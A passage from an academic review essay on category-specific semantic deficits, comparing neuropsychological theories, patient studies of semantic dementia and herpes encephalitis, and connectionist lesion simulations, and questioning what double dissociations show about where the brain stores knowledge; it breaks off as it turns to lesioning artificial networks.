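Gainotti has developed the most detailed alternative based on experience, a revised form of the sensory/functional theory. *The Role of Body-Related and Environmental Sources of Knowledge* (Gainotti, 2012) reviews studies in which healthy people rated how much each sense, and their own actions, contributed to their knowledge of different things. They rated vision highest for every category, followed by the other senses for living things and by actions and bodily sensations for man-made ones. The usual sites of damage fit these ratings. Damage to the front of the temporal lobes, where visual information is combined with sound, smell and taste, tends to affect knowledge of living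 things. The left frontal and parietal areas linked to man-made things process movement and touch.

This account explains why the damage is where it is, and why some patients lose knowledge of musical instruments along with animals, since people know both partly by sound. It is weaker at explaining patients who lose knowledge of only one kind of living thing and know as little about its sounds and uses as about its looks. In his 2015 paper, Gainotti concluded that the evidence did not yet allow a choice between innate and experience-based theories.

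The domain-specific hypothesis offers the best prospects for removal, because cutting out the tissue dedicated to a category would remove knowledge of that category. The cut might still be complicated, because in the later version that Mahon and Caramazza defend, a domain is a network of several regions, with separate parts for such things as the shape, movement and emotional significance of animals. The hypothesis also covers only a few categories with a long evolutionary history, which do not include virology.

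### Features that occur together

Correlated-structure theories attribute the deficits to differences in how features are related. A feature is shared if many things have it, such as the eyes that most animals have, and distinctive if few do, such as a tiger's stripes. Someone who knows only that a thing has eyes can tell that it is an animal, but not that it is a tiger.

Tyler and Moss set out the best-known version in 2001. They proposed that living things share many features that usually occur together, while their distinctive features are less connected to others. For example, you can infer little else about a tiger from its stripes. The distinctive features of man-made things are closely tied to their use, as a fork's tines are to spearing food. Tyler and Moss also assumed that features that occur together help preserve one another when the brain is damaged.

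Suppose damage destroys each feature independently with probability *d*, but the brain can recover a feature if any other feature in its group survives. A feature in a group of *n* is then lost only if damage destroys the whole group, so it survives with probability 1 − *d*ⁿ.

| Damage | Tiger's stripes (*n* = 1) | Fork's tines (*n* = 2) | Tiger's eyes (*n* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (*d* = 0.2) | 80% | 96% | Almost 100% |
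| Severe (*d* = 0.8) | 20% | 36% | 74% |

With mild damage, a person would confuse tigers with lions but still recognize forks. With severe damage, they would often recognize neither, but they would still know some general facts about tigers, while knowing very little about forks. So the deficit should affect living things first and shift to nonliving things as the damage worsens. The theory also explains why J.B.R. could often tell that something was an animal or a plant but not which one.

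In 1998, Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen used a neural network with separate regions for different types of features, but not for different categories. Both local and widespread damage to the network produced category-specific deficits. In their account, severe damage destroys whole groups of related features at once, so knowledge of living things suffers more as the disease gets worse, which is the opposite of what Tyler and Moss predicted.

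The two accounts disagree about whether related features protect one another or are lost together, and nobody knows enough about how damage spreads in the brain to settle this. Devlin and colleagues reported that their predictions fitted the patient data then available. But Mahon and Caramazza cite later comparisons of patients at different stages of degenerative disease that did not clearly support either prediction. These studies compared different people, so following the same people for years would be a better test.

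Double dissociations are harder for these theories to explain. *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment* (Hillis and Caramazza, 1991) describes one patient whose knowledge of animals was much better preserved than their knowledge of other common categories, and another who showed the opposite pattern. A theory in which the direction of the deficit depends on the severity of the damage can explain both patients only if their severity differed as the theory predicts.

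Mahon and Caramazza also question whether the theories avoid separate stores. They argue that different categories share only very abstract features, such as having mass. Eyes, fur and breathing occur together in animals, while handles, blades and cutting occur together in tools. If the brain keeps related features close together, it could end up with separate areas for animals and tools without any rule for sorting things by category.

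Without brain areas specialized for particular categories, a surgeon could control how much damage to cause but not which category it affected. An engineer working on a neural network can remove a pattern spread across many units by subtracting a direction. But if knowledge depends on shared features, the patterns for tigers and lions will overlap heavily, and removing one would damage the other.

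### Where opinion now stands

Mahon and Caramazza reported in 2009 that researchers broadly agreed that no single principle explains how the brain organizes knowledge of objects. They concluded that both the kind of object and the kind of information matter. Chen and colleagues' network combines elements of all three theories: tools depend more on action, animals share more features, and the brain's pathways determine which category each region comes to respond to most.

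Chen and colleagues' network also suggests that some category-specific deficits may develop after the damage. To imitate herpes encephalitis, they removed connections from a central layer that serves every category, and the network showed little sign of a category-specific deficit. They then retrained it, as a patient might relearn things while recovering. It relearned tools better than animals, because the intact layers for action and function could help with tools, and because animals are so similar that the damaged layer distinguished them poorly.

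More retraining widened the gap when the damage was severe and narrowed it when the damage was mild. Chen and colleagues found the same relationship in 19 published cases of herpes encephalitis, using the time since the illness as a measure of relearning, and in four patients whom researchers had tested repeatedly. The sample is small, and time is a rough measure of relearning. But if they are right, J.B.R.'s scores three years after his illness partly reflect what he relearned, so the scores are a poor guide to where his brain stored knowledge of animals before the illness.

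Researchers still disagree about how the brain organizes conceptual knowledge. Mazzuca, Fini and colleagues (2021), in *From Affordances to Abstract Words*, trace the debate to the sensory/functional and domain-specific theories. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Effects on the Neural Substrate of Conceptual Representations* describes a split between models in which all knowledge comes together in one brain area and models in which it comes together in several, such as separate areas for living and nonliving things.

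The areas that respond more to animals or to tools could be just as separate if they were learned as if they were innate, so Premise 2 depends on how separate they are and not on whether evolution or experience produced them. Recent work on patients gives little reason to expect clean boundaries. Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021) tested how well 64 people with damage to the underside of the visual cortex recognized words and faces, and stated their conclusion in the title, *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*. The study tested visual recognition, where the case for specialized areas is usually thought to be strongest, not semantic memory.

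Damage far from all these areas can also affect some categories more than others. *Category-Specific Semantic Impairment After Left Anterior Thalamic Infarction* (Takahashi, Kawamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a 41-year-old man who had a stroke in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. He understood and named some categories worse than others, mainly when the things were unfamiliar. The stroke did not directly damage any of the temporal or parietal areas where the theories place knowledge of animals or tools.

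## Semantic dementia: loss across all categories

Herpes encephalitis does much of its damage at the front of the temporal lobes, and many survivors, like J.B.R., lose mostly their knowledge of living things. Semantic dementia, a progressive disease, destroys much of the same tissue, yet most patients lose their knowledge of tools and vehicles as well as animals. If that tissue held a separate store of knowledge about living things, as premise 2 suggests, both diseases should impair that knowledge most.

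### Specific knowledge goes first

In 1975 Warrington described three patients who were slowly losing their knowledge of objects and words but otherwise had good language and still remembered recent events in their own lives. Silveri (2025), in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, writes that later cases have confirmed Warrington's observation that the more specific features of meaning disappear before the more general ones.

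People with semantic dementia speak fluently and grammatically, but a patient asked "How's your comprehension?" may reply "What's comprehension?" Patients also have trouble using objects correctly and identifying things by taste or smell, so the problem goes beyond language (Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph, 2018, *Concepts, Control, and Context*).

One patient named the same pictures four times over a year and a half. The patient called an elephant "elephant", then "horse", then "horse" again, and finally "animal". A chicken was a "chicken" twice, then a "bird", then an "animal". Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024) cite this case in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* and report the same decline in drawings. They asked 19 patients to draw things from their names, with no picture to copy. One patient's duck had two legs at first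 and four legs a year later. Another patient drew a horse with a mane and a bushy tail. After a year the mane was gone and the tail was a single line, and after two years the tail was gone too. Patients lose the features that set an animal apart, such as a camel's hump, and often replace them with features that most animals have.

Naming errors change in a regular way as the disease worsens. In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004) analysed 57 sessions in which 15 patients named 48 drawings. The more impaired the patients were, the more often they gave no name or only a general one. Wrong names from the same broad category, such as "dog" for a goat, became more common at first and then rarer. Patients seldom gave an artifact the name of an animal, or the reverse.

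Some patients have trouble remembering recent events. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *The neuropsychological profiles and semantic-critical regions of right semantic dementia*, tested 35 people in Shanghai with mild forms of the disease. After a delay, the patients recalled on average fewer than one of the 12 words they had heard, compared with almost six for healthy people. They may have done badly partly because they no longer knew what the words meant, but they also did worse than healthy people at redrawing an abstract figure from memory.

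The disease usually damages both temporal lobes, but one more than the other. In the Shanghai group, patients with more damage on the left named 37 of 140 pictures and those with more damage on the right named 58, while healthy people named 126. Damage mainly on the right tends to change social behaviour and make faces harder to recognize. The two sides therefore have somewhat different functions, but *A unified neurocognitive model of semantics language social behaviour and face recognition* reports that the severity of the general loss of knowledge depends on the total damage to both sides.

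### One hub for every concept

The most influential explanation is the hub-and-spoke model, which builds on an idea the neurologist Carl Wernicke had more than a century ago. The "spokes" are brain regions that each handle one kind of information, such as how things look, how they sound, how people handle them or what people say about them. The "hub", at the front of the temporal lobes, connects the spokes. When someone sees a dog and says "dog", or hears barking and pictures the animal, activity passes through the hub. All the hub's units help to represent all concepts, and no part of it specializes in one sense or category. Damage to the hub should therefore affect every category and every sense.

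The hub also has to group similar things together, and similarity in a single sense can be misleading. Rogers and colleagues built a network with a layer for visual features, a layer for words and a hub layer between them. They trained it on 48 objects to produce each object's appearance and description from its name, and its name and description from its appearance. In the training data, fruits looked rather like artifacts, but their descriptions differed from those of both artifacts and animals. In the trained hub, fruits formed their own cluster, closer to artifacts than to animals, an arrangement found in neither the visual nor the verbal data.

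When Rogers and colleagues deleted connections at random, the network made much the same naming errors as the patients. The hub represents a zebra and a horse with similar patterns of activity, and the network keeps them apart partly by activating the zebra's stripes in the visual layer, which supports the zebra pattern in the hub. If damage changes the hub's activity a little, the stripes no longer become active and the zebra pattern shifts towards the horse's. The network loses the name "zebra" before it loses "animal" because "animal" fits a much wider range of patterns. With enough damage, all the animals merge into one general pattern.

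Some researchers think the brain has no hub and that the spokes communicate directly. Anand and colleagues object that damage to a single region in such a system would not cause the loss across all senses and categories seen in semantic dementia.

Shtyrov, Efremov and colleagues (2023), in *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model*, reply that the computer models used to support the hub are somewhat circular. They say the models' designers assume that meaning is in the front of the temporal lobes, damage that part of the model and then find that meaning suffers. This criticism is only partly fair to Rogers and colleagues, whose hub learned its own patterns. But the hub was the only route between pictures and words in their network, so damage to it was bound to affect every category.

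Shtyrov and colleagues built a network of 12 brain areas without assigning meaning to any of them. Damage to the front temporal area still impaired word comprehension more than word repetition. The network also predicts that patients will lose more words for objects than for actions, because object words depend more on the visual areas next to the damage. If so, the loss in semantic dementia is broad but not perfectly even.

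### Two diseases compared

Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers (2007), in *Neural basis of category-specific semantic deficits for living things*, tried to explain why semantic dementia and herpes encephalitis, which damage the same brain region, have such different effects. Earlier studies had tested 30 people with semantic dementia on properly matched categories, and only one did worse on living things. By contrast, herpes encephalitis accounts for nearly half of all published cases of that deficit.

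The study compared seven semantic dementia patients with seven encephalitis patients. To make sure that neither group was simply more impaired, it matched them on a comprehension test in which patients heard a word and chose the right picture from ten. The encephalitis patients scored 90% and the semantic dementia patients 86%. But the groups differed greatly in memory. Five of the seven semantic dementia patients could redraw a complicated figure normally after 45 minutes, while the encephalitis patients remembered almost nothing of it.

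The main test had 30 pictures of animals and 30 of artifacts, matched for familiarity, word frequency, word length and how easy they were to imagine. Another test had 14 photographs of each kind and asked for specific names, such as "kingfisher" instead of "bird" and "Rolls Royce" instead of "car".

| Group | Names asked for | Animals | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herpes encephalitis | Ordinary | 61% | 83% |
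| Semantic dementia | Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Herpes encephalitis | Specific | 28% | 34% |
| Semantic dementia | Specific | 26% | 27% |

With ordinary names, six of the seven encephalitis patients did significantly worse on animals than on artifacts. Only four of the semantic dementia patients took this test, and none had that deficit. One of them, M.A., did significantly better on animals, naming 57% of them and 23% of the artifacts. The sample is small, but earlier studies gave the same test to more than 20 people with semantic dementia and found no category effect either. All seven semantic dementia patients took a shorter test, on which they named a little under half of both the animals and the artifacts.

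No encephalitis patient was reliably worse at giving specific names for animals than for artifacts. The test's difficulty doesn't fully explain this, since the best of them, J.F., named half of the animals and half of the artifacts. A small disadvantage for animals may remain, because five of the seven patients still scored slightly lower on them, and a test with 14 pictures of each kind could miss a small difference.

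These results count against the idea that encephalitis destroys a store of animal knowledge. A patient who has lost that store should do worse on animals than on artifacts, whether the correct answer is "bird" or "kingfisher". Lambon Ralph and colleagues concluded that their encephalitis patients "do not really have a category-specific impairment at all". In their view, these patients have trouble telling similar things apart, and the animals in most tests are more alike than the artifacts. Specific names are hard in both categories because kinds of dog closely resemble one another, as do makes of car.

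### Why noise affects animals more

To test this explanation, Lambon Ralph and colleagues used a new version of the hub network, with 30 living and 30 man-made items. Each set had six groups of five, such as birds, dogs and fish in the living set and cars and boats in the man-made set. Items within a group were very similar in both sets. The animal groups also had a lot in common with one another, while the man-made groups had little. All 60 items used the same hub units.

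The researchers then damaged the connections to, from and within the hub in one of two ways. To imitate semantic dementia, they deleted some of the connections. To imitate encephalitis, they kept every connection but added noise, which strengthened or weakened each one by a random amount. They repeated each kind of damage 25 times at every level of severity, and compared the networks with the patients at the levels where both matched words to pictures equally well. The network with deleted connections was equally bad at naming animals and artifacts. The network with noise was worse at naming animals than artifacts, by about as much as the encephalitis patients were.

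A toy example shows how noise can do this. Suppose the hub represents each item as a point on a line, with neighbouring animals 1 unit apart and neighbouring artifacts 3 units apart. Damage shifts the activity for an item by a random amount, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ of 0.5. The system then gives the name of the nearest item. It confuses an item with the neighbour on one side if the shift in that direction is more than half the distance *d* between them, so

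probability of confusion = 1 − Φ(*d* / 2σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed value falls less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. For animals, the halfway point is 1 standard deviation away, and for artifacts it is 3. The table adds breeds of dog and makes of car, both 0.5 units apart.

| Items | Distance *d* | Confusion with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 1 | 16% |
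| Two artifacts | 3 | 0.1% |
| Two breeds of dog | 0.5 | 31% |
| Two makes of car | 0.5 | 31% |

The damaged system confuses animals with each other more than a hundred times as often as artifacts, although it stores nothing by category and the noise is the same for every item. For specific names, the difference between animals and artifacts disappears and performance gets worse, as in the patients. More noise would affect artifacts too. With σ = 1.5, the system would confuse two animals 37% of the time and two artifacts 16% of the time.

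Deleting connections mainly weakens the signals. Suppose a name needs a signal of at least 0.5, and damage reduces every signal from 1 to 0.4. The system then names nothing, however far apart the items are. In the real network, deletion also distorts the signals somewhat. Because animals are all similar, a weak signal for one can still bring the hub to a pattern that suits animals in general, but the hub may then settle on the wrong animal. Artifacts have no such general pattern, so a weak signal for one often produces no name. Despite this difference, the network makes about as many errors on animals as on artifacts.

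Lambon Ralph and colleagues chose noise because they expected it to produce an animal deficit, so getting that deficit is weak evidence that encephalitis works the same way. The network's other predictions are a better test. It predicted that the category effect would shrink greatly for specific names, and that semantic dementia patients would name fewer things than encephalitis patients who understood words equally well. The second prediction held for both animals and artifacts. The network also predicted different errors. For example, when shown a fox, encephalitis patients should more often say "dog", and semantic dementia patients should more often say "animal" or nothing. To compare groups with similar overall scores, the researchers used the four semantic dementia patients who were best at naming and the four encephalitis patients who were worst. Their errors differed as predicted.

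Crowding does not explain patients like V.E.R., who had more trouble with objects than with animals, the opposite of what it predicts. Lambon Ralph and colleagues suggest that these patients have damage to the links between what they know about an object and how they use it.

### Relearning and the site of the damage

It is unclear what noise in a network's connections would correspond to in brain tissue. Lambon Ralph and colleagues suggested three possibilities: encephalitis may damage the tissue differently, it may also disrupt frontal areas that control the use of knowledge, or the noise may represent a damaged brain that has partly relearned. They doubted the frontal explanation because stroke patients with poor control of their knowledge do not have a category-specific deficit.

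Chen and colleagues found an animal deficit after retraining their damaged network. This deficit fits the third possibility and did not require noise. To imitate semantic dementia, they deleted connections to and from the hub in the same way but did not retrain the network, because the disease keeps getting worse. This time they found no category effect.

Another simulation of encephalitis deleted more of the connections between the hub and the outer fusiform gyrus, the area that responds more to animals. This network did worse on animals even without retraining. Either relearning or uneven damage could therefore explain the difference between the diseases, and both may contribute.

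A brain organized like this network could have outer areas that respond more strongly to animals or tools and still lose knowledge of everything when damage reaches the hub. Damage to the network's outer regions had narrower effects. When Chen and colleagues deleted connections within and between the areas for objects' functions and the back of the middle temporal gyrus, the network did slightly worse on artifacts. This matches a study of 30 people after surgery to remove tumours from a temporal lobe, whose scores for naming nonliving things were lower by 2 to 21 percentage points. These are differences of degree, so cutting through such a region would not cleanly remove knowledge of artifacts.

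The exact site of the damage may also matter, since encephalitis tends to extend further towards the inner side of the temporal lobe than semantic dementia does. In *The perirhinal cortex and conceptual processing*, Wright, Randall and colleagues (2015) studied 14 people with damage to the temporal or occipital lobe. Those whose damage included the perirhinal cortex, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, did worse with easily confused things. In one test, participants saw a word and then a picture and decided whether they matched. Some of the mismatched pairs were close in meaning, such as a panther and a tiger or a trombone and a trumpet, and others were further apart, such as a beaver and a tiger.

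This supports the view that similarity matters more than category. But it also suggests that the ability to tell similar things apart depends on a particular part of the brain, so the two diseases might differ because of where as well as how they damage the brain. Damage to the perirhinal cortex cannot be the whole explanation, because Wright and colleagues also cite a patient with a deficit for living things whose perirhinal cortex was intact.

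### Uneven losses in semantic dementia

Semantic dementia does not affect all knowledge equally. Patients usually keep simple knowledge of numbers. Shebani, Patterson and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic word category processing in semantic dementia and posterior cortical atrophy*, argue that researchers may have missed other differences by comparing very broad categories, such as living and man-made things. They asked ten patients to tell real words from invented ones. The patients had the most trouble with colour words, such as "yellow", and did better with similarly common shape words, such as "oval". However, this task tests whether people recognize a word, and someone could fail to recognize "yellow" and still know the colour of a banana.

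A few patients keep abstract words much better than concrete ones, though most people find abstract words harder. Warrington's patient A.B. explained 85% of abstract words but only 24% of concrete ones. He described a pact as a "friendly agreement" but said he had forgotten what "hay" and "needle" meant. S.B.Y., who had encephalitis, showed a similar pattern. In *Is there a semantic system for abstract words?*, Shallice and Cooper (2013) argue that abstract words depend partly on another system, probably in the left frontal lobe, which semantic dementia spares until its later stages.

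Others suspect that such patients were unusual before they fell ill. Hoffman and Lambon Ralph gave seven semantic dementia patients seven comprehension tests, and none did significantly better on abstract words on any test. Three did significantly better on concrete words overall, and three did about equally well on both. Shallice and Cooper point out that the study had no healthy comparison group. If healthy people find the abstract words harder, a patient who does equally well on both may have lost more of the concrete ones.

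Loiselle and colleagues did compare brain surgery patients with healthy people. On a synonym test, seven patients who had had the front of one temporal lobe removed scored 1.06 standard deviations below healthy people for abstract words and 3.53 below for concrete ones. Fifteen patients who had lost the amygdala and hippocampus on one side, deeper in the temporal lobe, scored about 2.2 below for both. The front of the temporal lobe therefore seems to matter more for concrete words, which fits A.B.'s scores and makes it less likely that he was just unusual.

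This doesn't show that abstract words need a separate store. Hoffman and colleagues later trained a network in which a single hub represented both abstract and concrete words. The network learned both kinds from the words that tend to occur near them, and it also learned concrete words from what the things they name look like and how people use them.

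## What a selective deficit shows about where knowledge is stored

Premise 2 is an inference from what patients lose to how a healthy brain stores knowledge. The hub network that simulated encephalitis is a reason for caution about this inference, because it lost more knowledge of animals than of artifacts even though all its items used the same units. Neuropsychologists have argued since the 1950s about when the inference is justified.

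### Unequal difficulty

A patient who does much worse on one task than on another shows a single dissociation. Often this only means that one task is harder. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, even though walking also depends on the knee. Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* that Tim Shallice made the same point in 1988 about a patient who can read common words but not rare ones.

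In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stricter test, the double dissociation, which requires two patients with opposite deficits. Difficulty alone seems unable to explain such a pair, just as no ordinary knee injury lets a person run but not walk.

Shallice showed that damage to a single store can sometimes produce a selective deficit. Suppose knowledge of animals and tools depends on one store, and that as damage increases, performance on animals falls steadily while performance on tools holds up at first and then collapses.

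| Patient | Store remaining | Animals | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (mild damage) | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| B (severe damage) | 30% | 30% | 10% |

Two patients can show opposite deficits even if they differ only in how much damage they have. Patient A may do worse on animals than on tools, and patient B the reverse, while A, who has less damage, does better than B on both tasks. Shallice therefore required that each patient do better than the other on one of the tasks. This cannot happen if a single store serves both tasks and more damage never improves performance.

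Two people with reading disorders meet this requirement. Bullinaria reports in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that C.A.V. could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while P.W. could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. M.A., the semantic dementia patient who did better on animals, does not meet it when compared with the average encephalitis patient. The encephalitis patients showed the opposite pattern, but they did better than M.A. on both categories.

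### What the inference takes for granted

Even when two patients pass Shallice's test, the step to separate stores needs further assumptions. Davies lists three, two of which Alfonso Caramazza had set out in 1986:

- The mind consists of somewhat independent components.
- Brain damage can impair or remove components, but it does not create new ones or reorganize the rest.
- All healthy people have the same components.

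The assumption that components are independent is close to what premise 2 is supposed to prove. Someone who already accepts it can use patients' deficits to identify the components, but those deficits are much weaker evidence for someone who doubts it.

Relearning challenges the assumption that damage only removes parts of a system. Davies points out that a patient who finds a new way to do a task may just be using intact components differently, which the assumption allows. But Chen and colleagues' network developed its animal deficit while retraining changed the remaining connections, so more than removal was involved.

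People may also differ before they fall ill in ways that change the effects of brain damage. In a 1997 model of reading aloud, David Plaut varied how much the network relied on word meanings versus a direct route from spelling to sound. Depending on that balance, the same damage to the route through meaning could have quite different effects on reading irregular words such as "pint".

Evidence that two components are distinct also doesn't show that they are in different places, which is what Premise 2 is about. Teuber's definition required the two patients to have damage in different locations, but cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this requirement because they wanted to know how the mind works rather than where in the brain it does so. Two components could be distinct in function and still be mixed together in the same tissue.

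Damage in different places can also cause different deficits within a single component. One of Shallice's examples is a pair of patients with blind spots. One can see at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the reverse pattern. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet both positions belong to one continuous map of the visual field. A surgeon could remove vision at one position and spare the other, even though the brain has no separate module for either.

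### Opposite deficits in one network

Davies describes another possibility, in which two parts of a system contribute to both tasks, but each task relies more on one of them. Plaut (1995) demonstrated this with a word-reading network from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). The network produces contrasting deficits like those of C.A.V. and P.W.

The network's 32 letter units connected through 10 hidden units to 98 units for features of meaning. The meaning units exchanged signals with 10 "clean-up" units, which pulled a roughly correct pattern towards the exact meaning of a word. Another part turned meaning into pronunciation, using 61 units for speech sounds. The network learned 40 words. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, but no connection was reserved for either kind.

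When Plaut removed 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden units, the network became much worse at abstract words and kept more of the concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. The path from the letters produces a first approximation of a word's meaning, and the clean-up units refine it. A concrete word has many related features, which the clean-up units can often use to repair a poor approximation. They are less able to do this for abstract words, which depend more on the path from the letters.

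Farah and McClelland's network at least kept visual and functional knowledge in separate units. Plaut's did not divide knowledge by content at all.

Bullinaria accepts these results but thinks that much of the dispute about them is over the word "module". The two sets of connections do different jobs, one approximating a meaning and the other refining it, and the opposite deficits reflect that difference. So the double dissociation revealed a real division in the network, but a researcher who took it for a division between abstract and concrete words would have been wrong.

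Bullinaria is more worried about small networks. In one with 30 hidden units, the signal through a single connection was often larger than the total reaching an output unit, because the other signals largely cancelled out. Cutting one connection could completely change an answer, and chance determined which items were affected. This was rare with 100 hidden units. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had earlier found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as networks got larger.

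Using a larger network does not entirely remove the problem. Bullinaria later trained a network with 100 hidden units on items that followed a rule and on exceptions that appeared about 30 times as often. Light damage mostly affected the regular items, and heavier damage mostly affected the exceptions. Choosing the right amounts of two kinds of damage produced a double dissociation that passed Shallice's test. This result required a careful balance between the items' regularity and frequency, but common words in real languages do tend to be irregular.

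Malharin and colleagues used a simpler network than Plaut's, with no hidden units. Its 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units, which also connected to one another. They trained ten of these networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words until the networks performed similarly on both. They then made ten copies of each network and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Cutting connections from letters to meaning usually reduced performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies did worse on concrete words. Cutting connections among the meaning units almost always reduced performance on concrete words more.

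Damage to one site could therefore cause either deficit, depending on which connections happened to be lost. But Malharin and colleagues counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small, and we should expect small differences in both directions. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett argue that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are just the two tails of a bell curve.

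Suppose that random damage harms two categories equally on average, but the gap between them varies from one damaged network to the next with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Out of 100 networks, about two will do worse on the first category by more than 10 points, and about two will do worse on the second by that much. Testing them again won't make the gaps go away, because each network has permanently lost a particular set of connections. A report that included only those four networks would appear to show a convincing double dissociation. J.B.R.'s gap of 71 points between objects and living things is much too large for a standard deviation of 5 points, so random variation could explain it only if the effects of damage varied enormously between patients.

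### The effect of the training data

Which category suffers sometimes depends on what a network learned. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs. Unimpaired, it got every verb right. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions. In another version, they kept all the connections but often deleted the regular ending from the training examples, as if a child had trouble hearing the "d" in "loved". This version learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions. McClelland and Lupyan do not claim that any real child has exactly this hearing problem, but the result shows that a selective deficit can occur without damage to a store of knowledge.

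The training data also matter for the comparison between semantic dementia and encephalitis. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) trained the hub network on two sets of 48 items. One set came with a public version of the software, and they generated the other using the method Rogers and colleagues published in 2004. In both sets, animals were more alike than artifacts. Neither was the set of 60 items used for the 2007 results.

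They trained 20 networks for each set, damaged every network ten times at each level of severity, and tested it on naming items from their visual features. They also added two kinds of damage not used in the 2007 study.

| Damage | Items from the software | Items from the 2004 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | No difference | Artifacts worse |
| Adding noise to connections | Animals worse | Animals worse, by less |
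| Removing hub units | Animals slightly worse | Artifacts slightly worse |
| Weakening all connections | Animals slightly worse | Artifacts slightly worse |

With the items from the software, Guest and colleagues reproduced the 2007 results, in which cutting connections affected both categories equally and noise affected animals more. With the items from the recipe, cutting connections produced a deficit for artifacts, which semantic dementia patients do not usually show. To check whether this was a fluke, they generated 20 versions of the recipe set. The results for cutting connections and adding noise held up, but the other two kinds of damage had no clear effect in either direction.

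The cause was the number of features each animal had, which nobody had treated as important. Animals had about 42 features each in the software's set and 36 in the recipe's, while artifacts had about 25 in both. When Guest and colleagues gave the recipe's animals as many features as the software's, the network behaved as it had with the software's set. Cutting connections affects both categories equally only if the effect of animals having more features cancels out the effect of their being more similar to one another.

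They also question the idea that cutting connections mainly weakens the network's signals, which was part of the 2007 explanation. Between 43% and 54% of the weights in each part of the trained networks were positive, so cutting connections at random removes about as many signals that suppress activity as signals that increase it.

The 2007 account of semantic dementia is therefore less secure than it looked. Its account of encephalitis holds up better, because noise harmed knowledge of animals more than knowledge of artifacts with both sets of items. The main point for premise 2 is that networks with the same design, including a single shared hub, could lose mostly knowledge of animals, mostly knowledge of artifacts, or both equally, depending on the kind of damage and the statistics of the training items.

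### Lesions in a chip that engineers understand

Researchers who infer from a patient's deficit where the brain stores knowledge can't check their answer, because no one has a complete account of how the brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor from the Apple I and early Atari consoles that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

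In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. By the usual reasoning in lesion studies, these would be "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

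The chip that Jonas and Kording studied has no transistors dedicated to a single game. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that any program can use. Presumably one of the three games needed a particular operation to start and the other two did not. Jonas and Kording expect that we could learn little about other games from a transistor's apparent link to one.

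The comparison has limits, because a brain is far more redundant than this chip and losing one neuron rarely matters. Jonas and Kording also blame the tests as much as the lesions. Starting a game takes many different operations, and they think lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. They accept that removing something larger, such as the console's graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour.

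*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes such a case. An imaginary neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, picks out the few with no picture, and finds that they all have damage to the video card. She has correctly found a part that the picture depends on, although she still doesn't know how the computer works. Her method succeeds because computers have a part dedicated to video. But the same method would have picked out a Donkey Kong transistor, so she cannot tell from the lesions alone whether a part is dedicated to the function that is lost when it is damaged.

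### In defence of lesion evidence

Davies thinks these criticisms target a rule that neuropsychologists never followed. No finding in any science logically guarantees the theory that explains it. A double dissociation is evidence for separate components if they explain it better than the alternatives do. Network models are useful because they supply more alternatives to compare.

Shallice's best example comes from memory research. According to the leading theory of the 1960s, new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The case of H.M. fitted this theory. After parts of both his temporal lobes were removed, he could repeat six digits but could not form lasting memories of new events. Then Elizabeth Warrington told Shallice about K.F., who had a head injury. K.F. could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new pairs of words normally. Shallice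 replied that this was theoretically impossible. They later published the case, which helped shift opinion towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

K.F. was decisive because he contradicted a definite prediction of the old theory. Chater rejects double dissociation as a general method for discovering how the mind is organized, but agrees that even a single dissociation can be a serious problem for some models. He cites people who can still read familiar words but not made-up ones. In the debate about categories, E.W. was a similar counterexample to Farah and McClelland's network.

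Researchers need several kinds of consistent evidence to support separate stores, rather than only rule out a rival explanation. Davies argues that a double dissociation is stronger evidence when the two patients have damage in different places. Repeated cases with similar damage make chance a less likely explanation, and researchers can use imaging to check whether the same regions respond differently in healthy people. They then have to show, with an explicit model, that the proposed organization would produce the deficits.

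Research on animals and tools includes evidence from the sites of patients' damage, from imaging, and from Chen and colleagues' network, which fits both. But the outer regions of that network differ only in degree. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some regions matter more for animals and others more for tools, which is weaker than premise 2.

### Controls for lesion studies

The same mistakes are possible when researchers lesion an artificial network, including a language model. But they can run checks there that nobody could run on patients:

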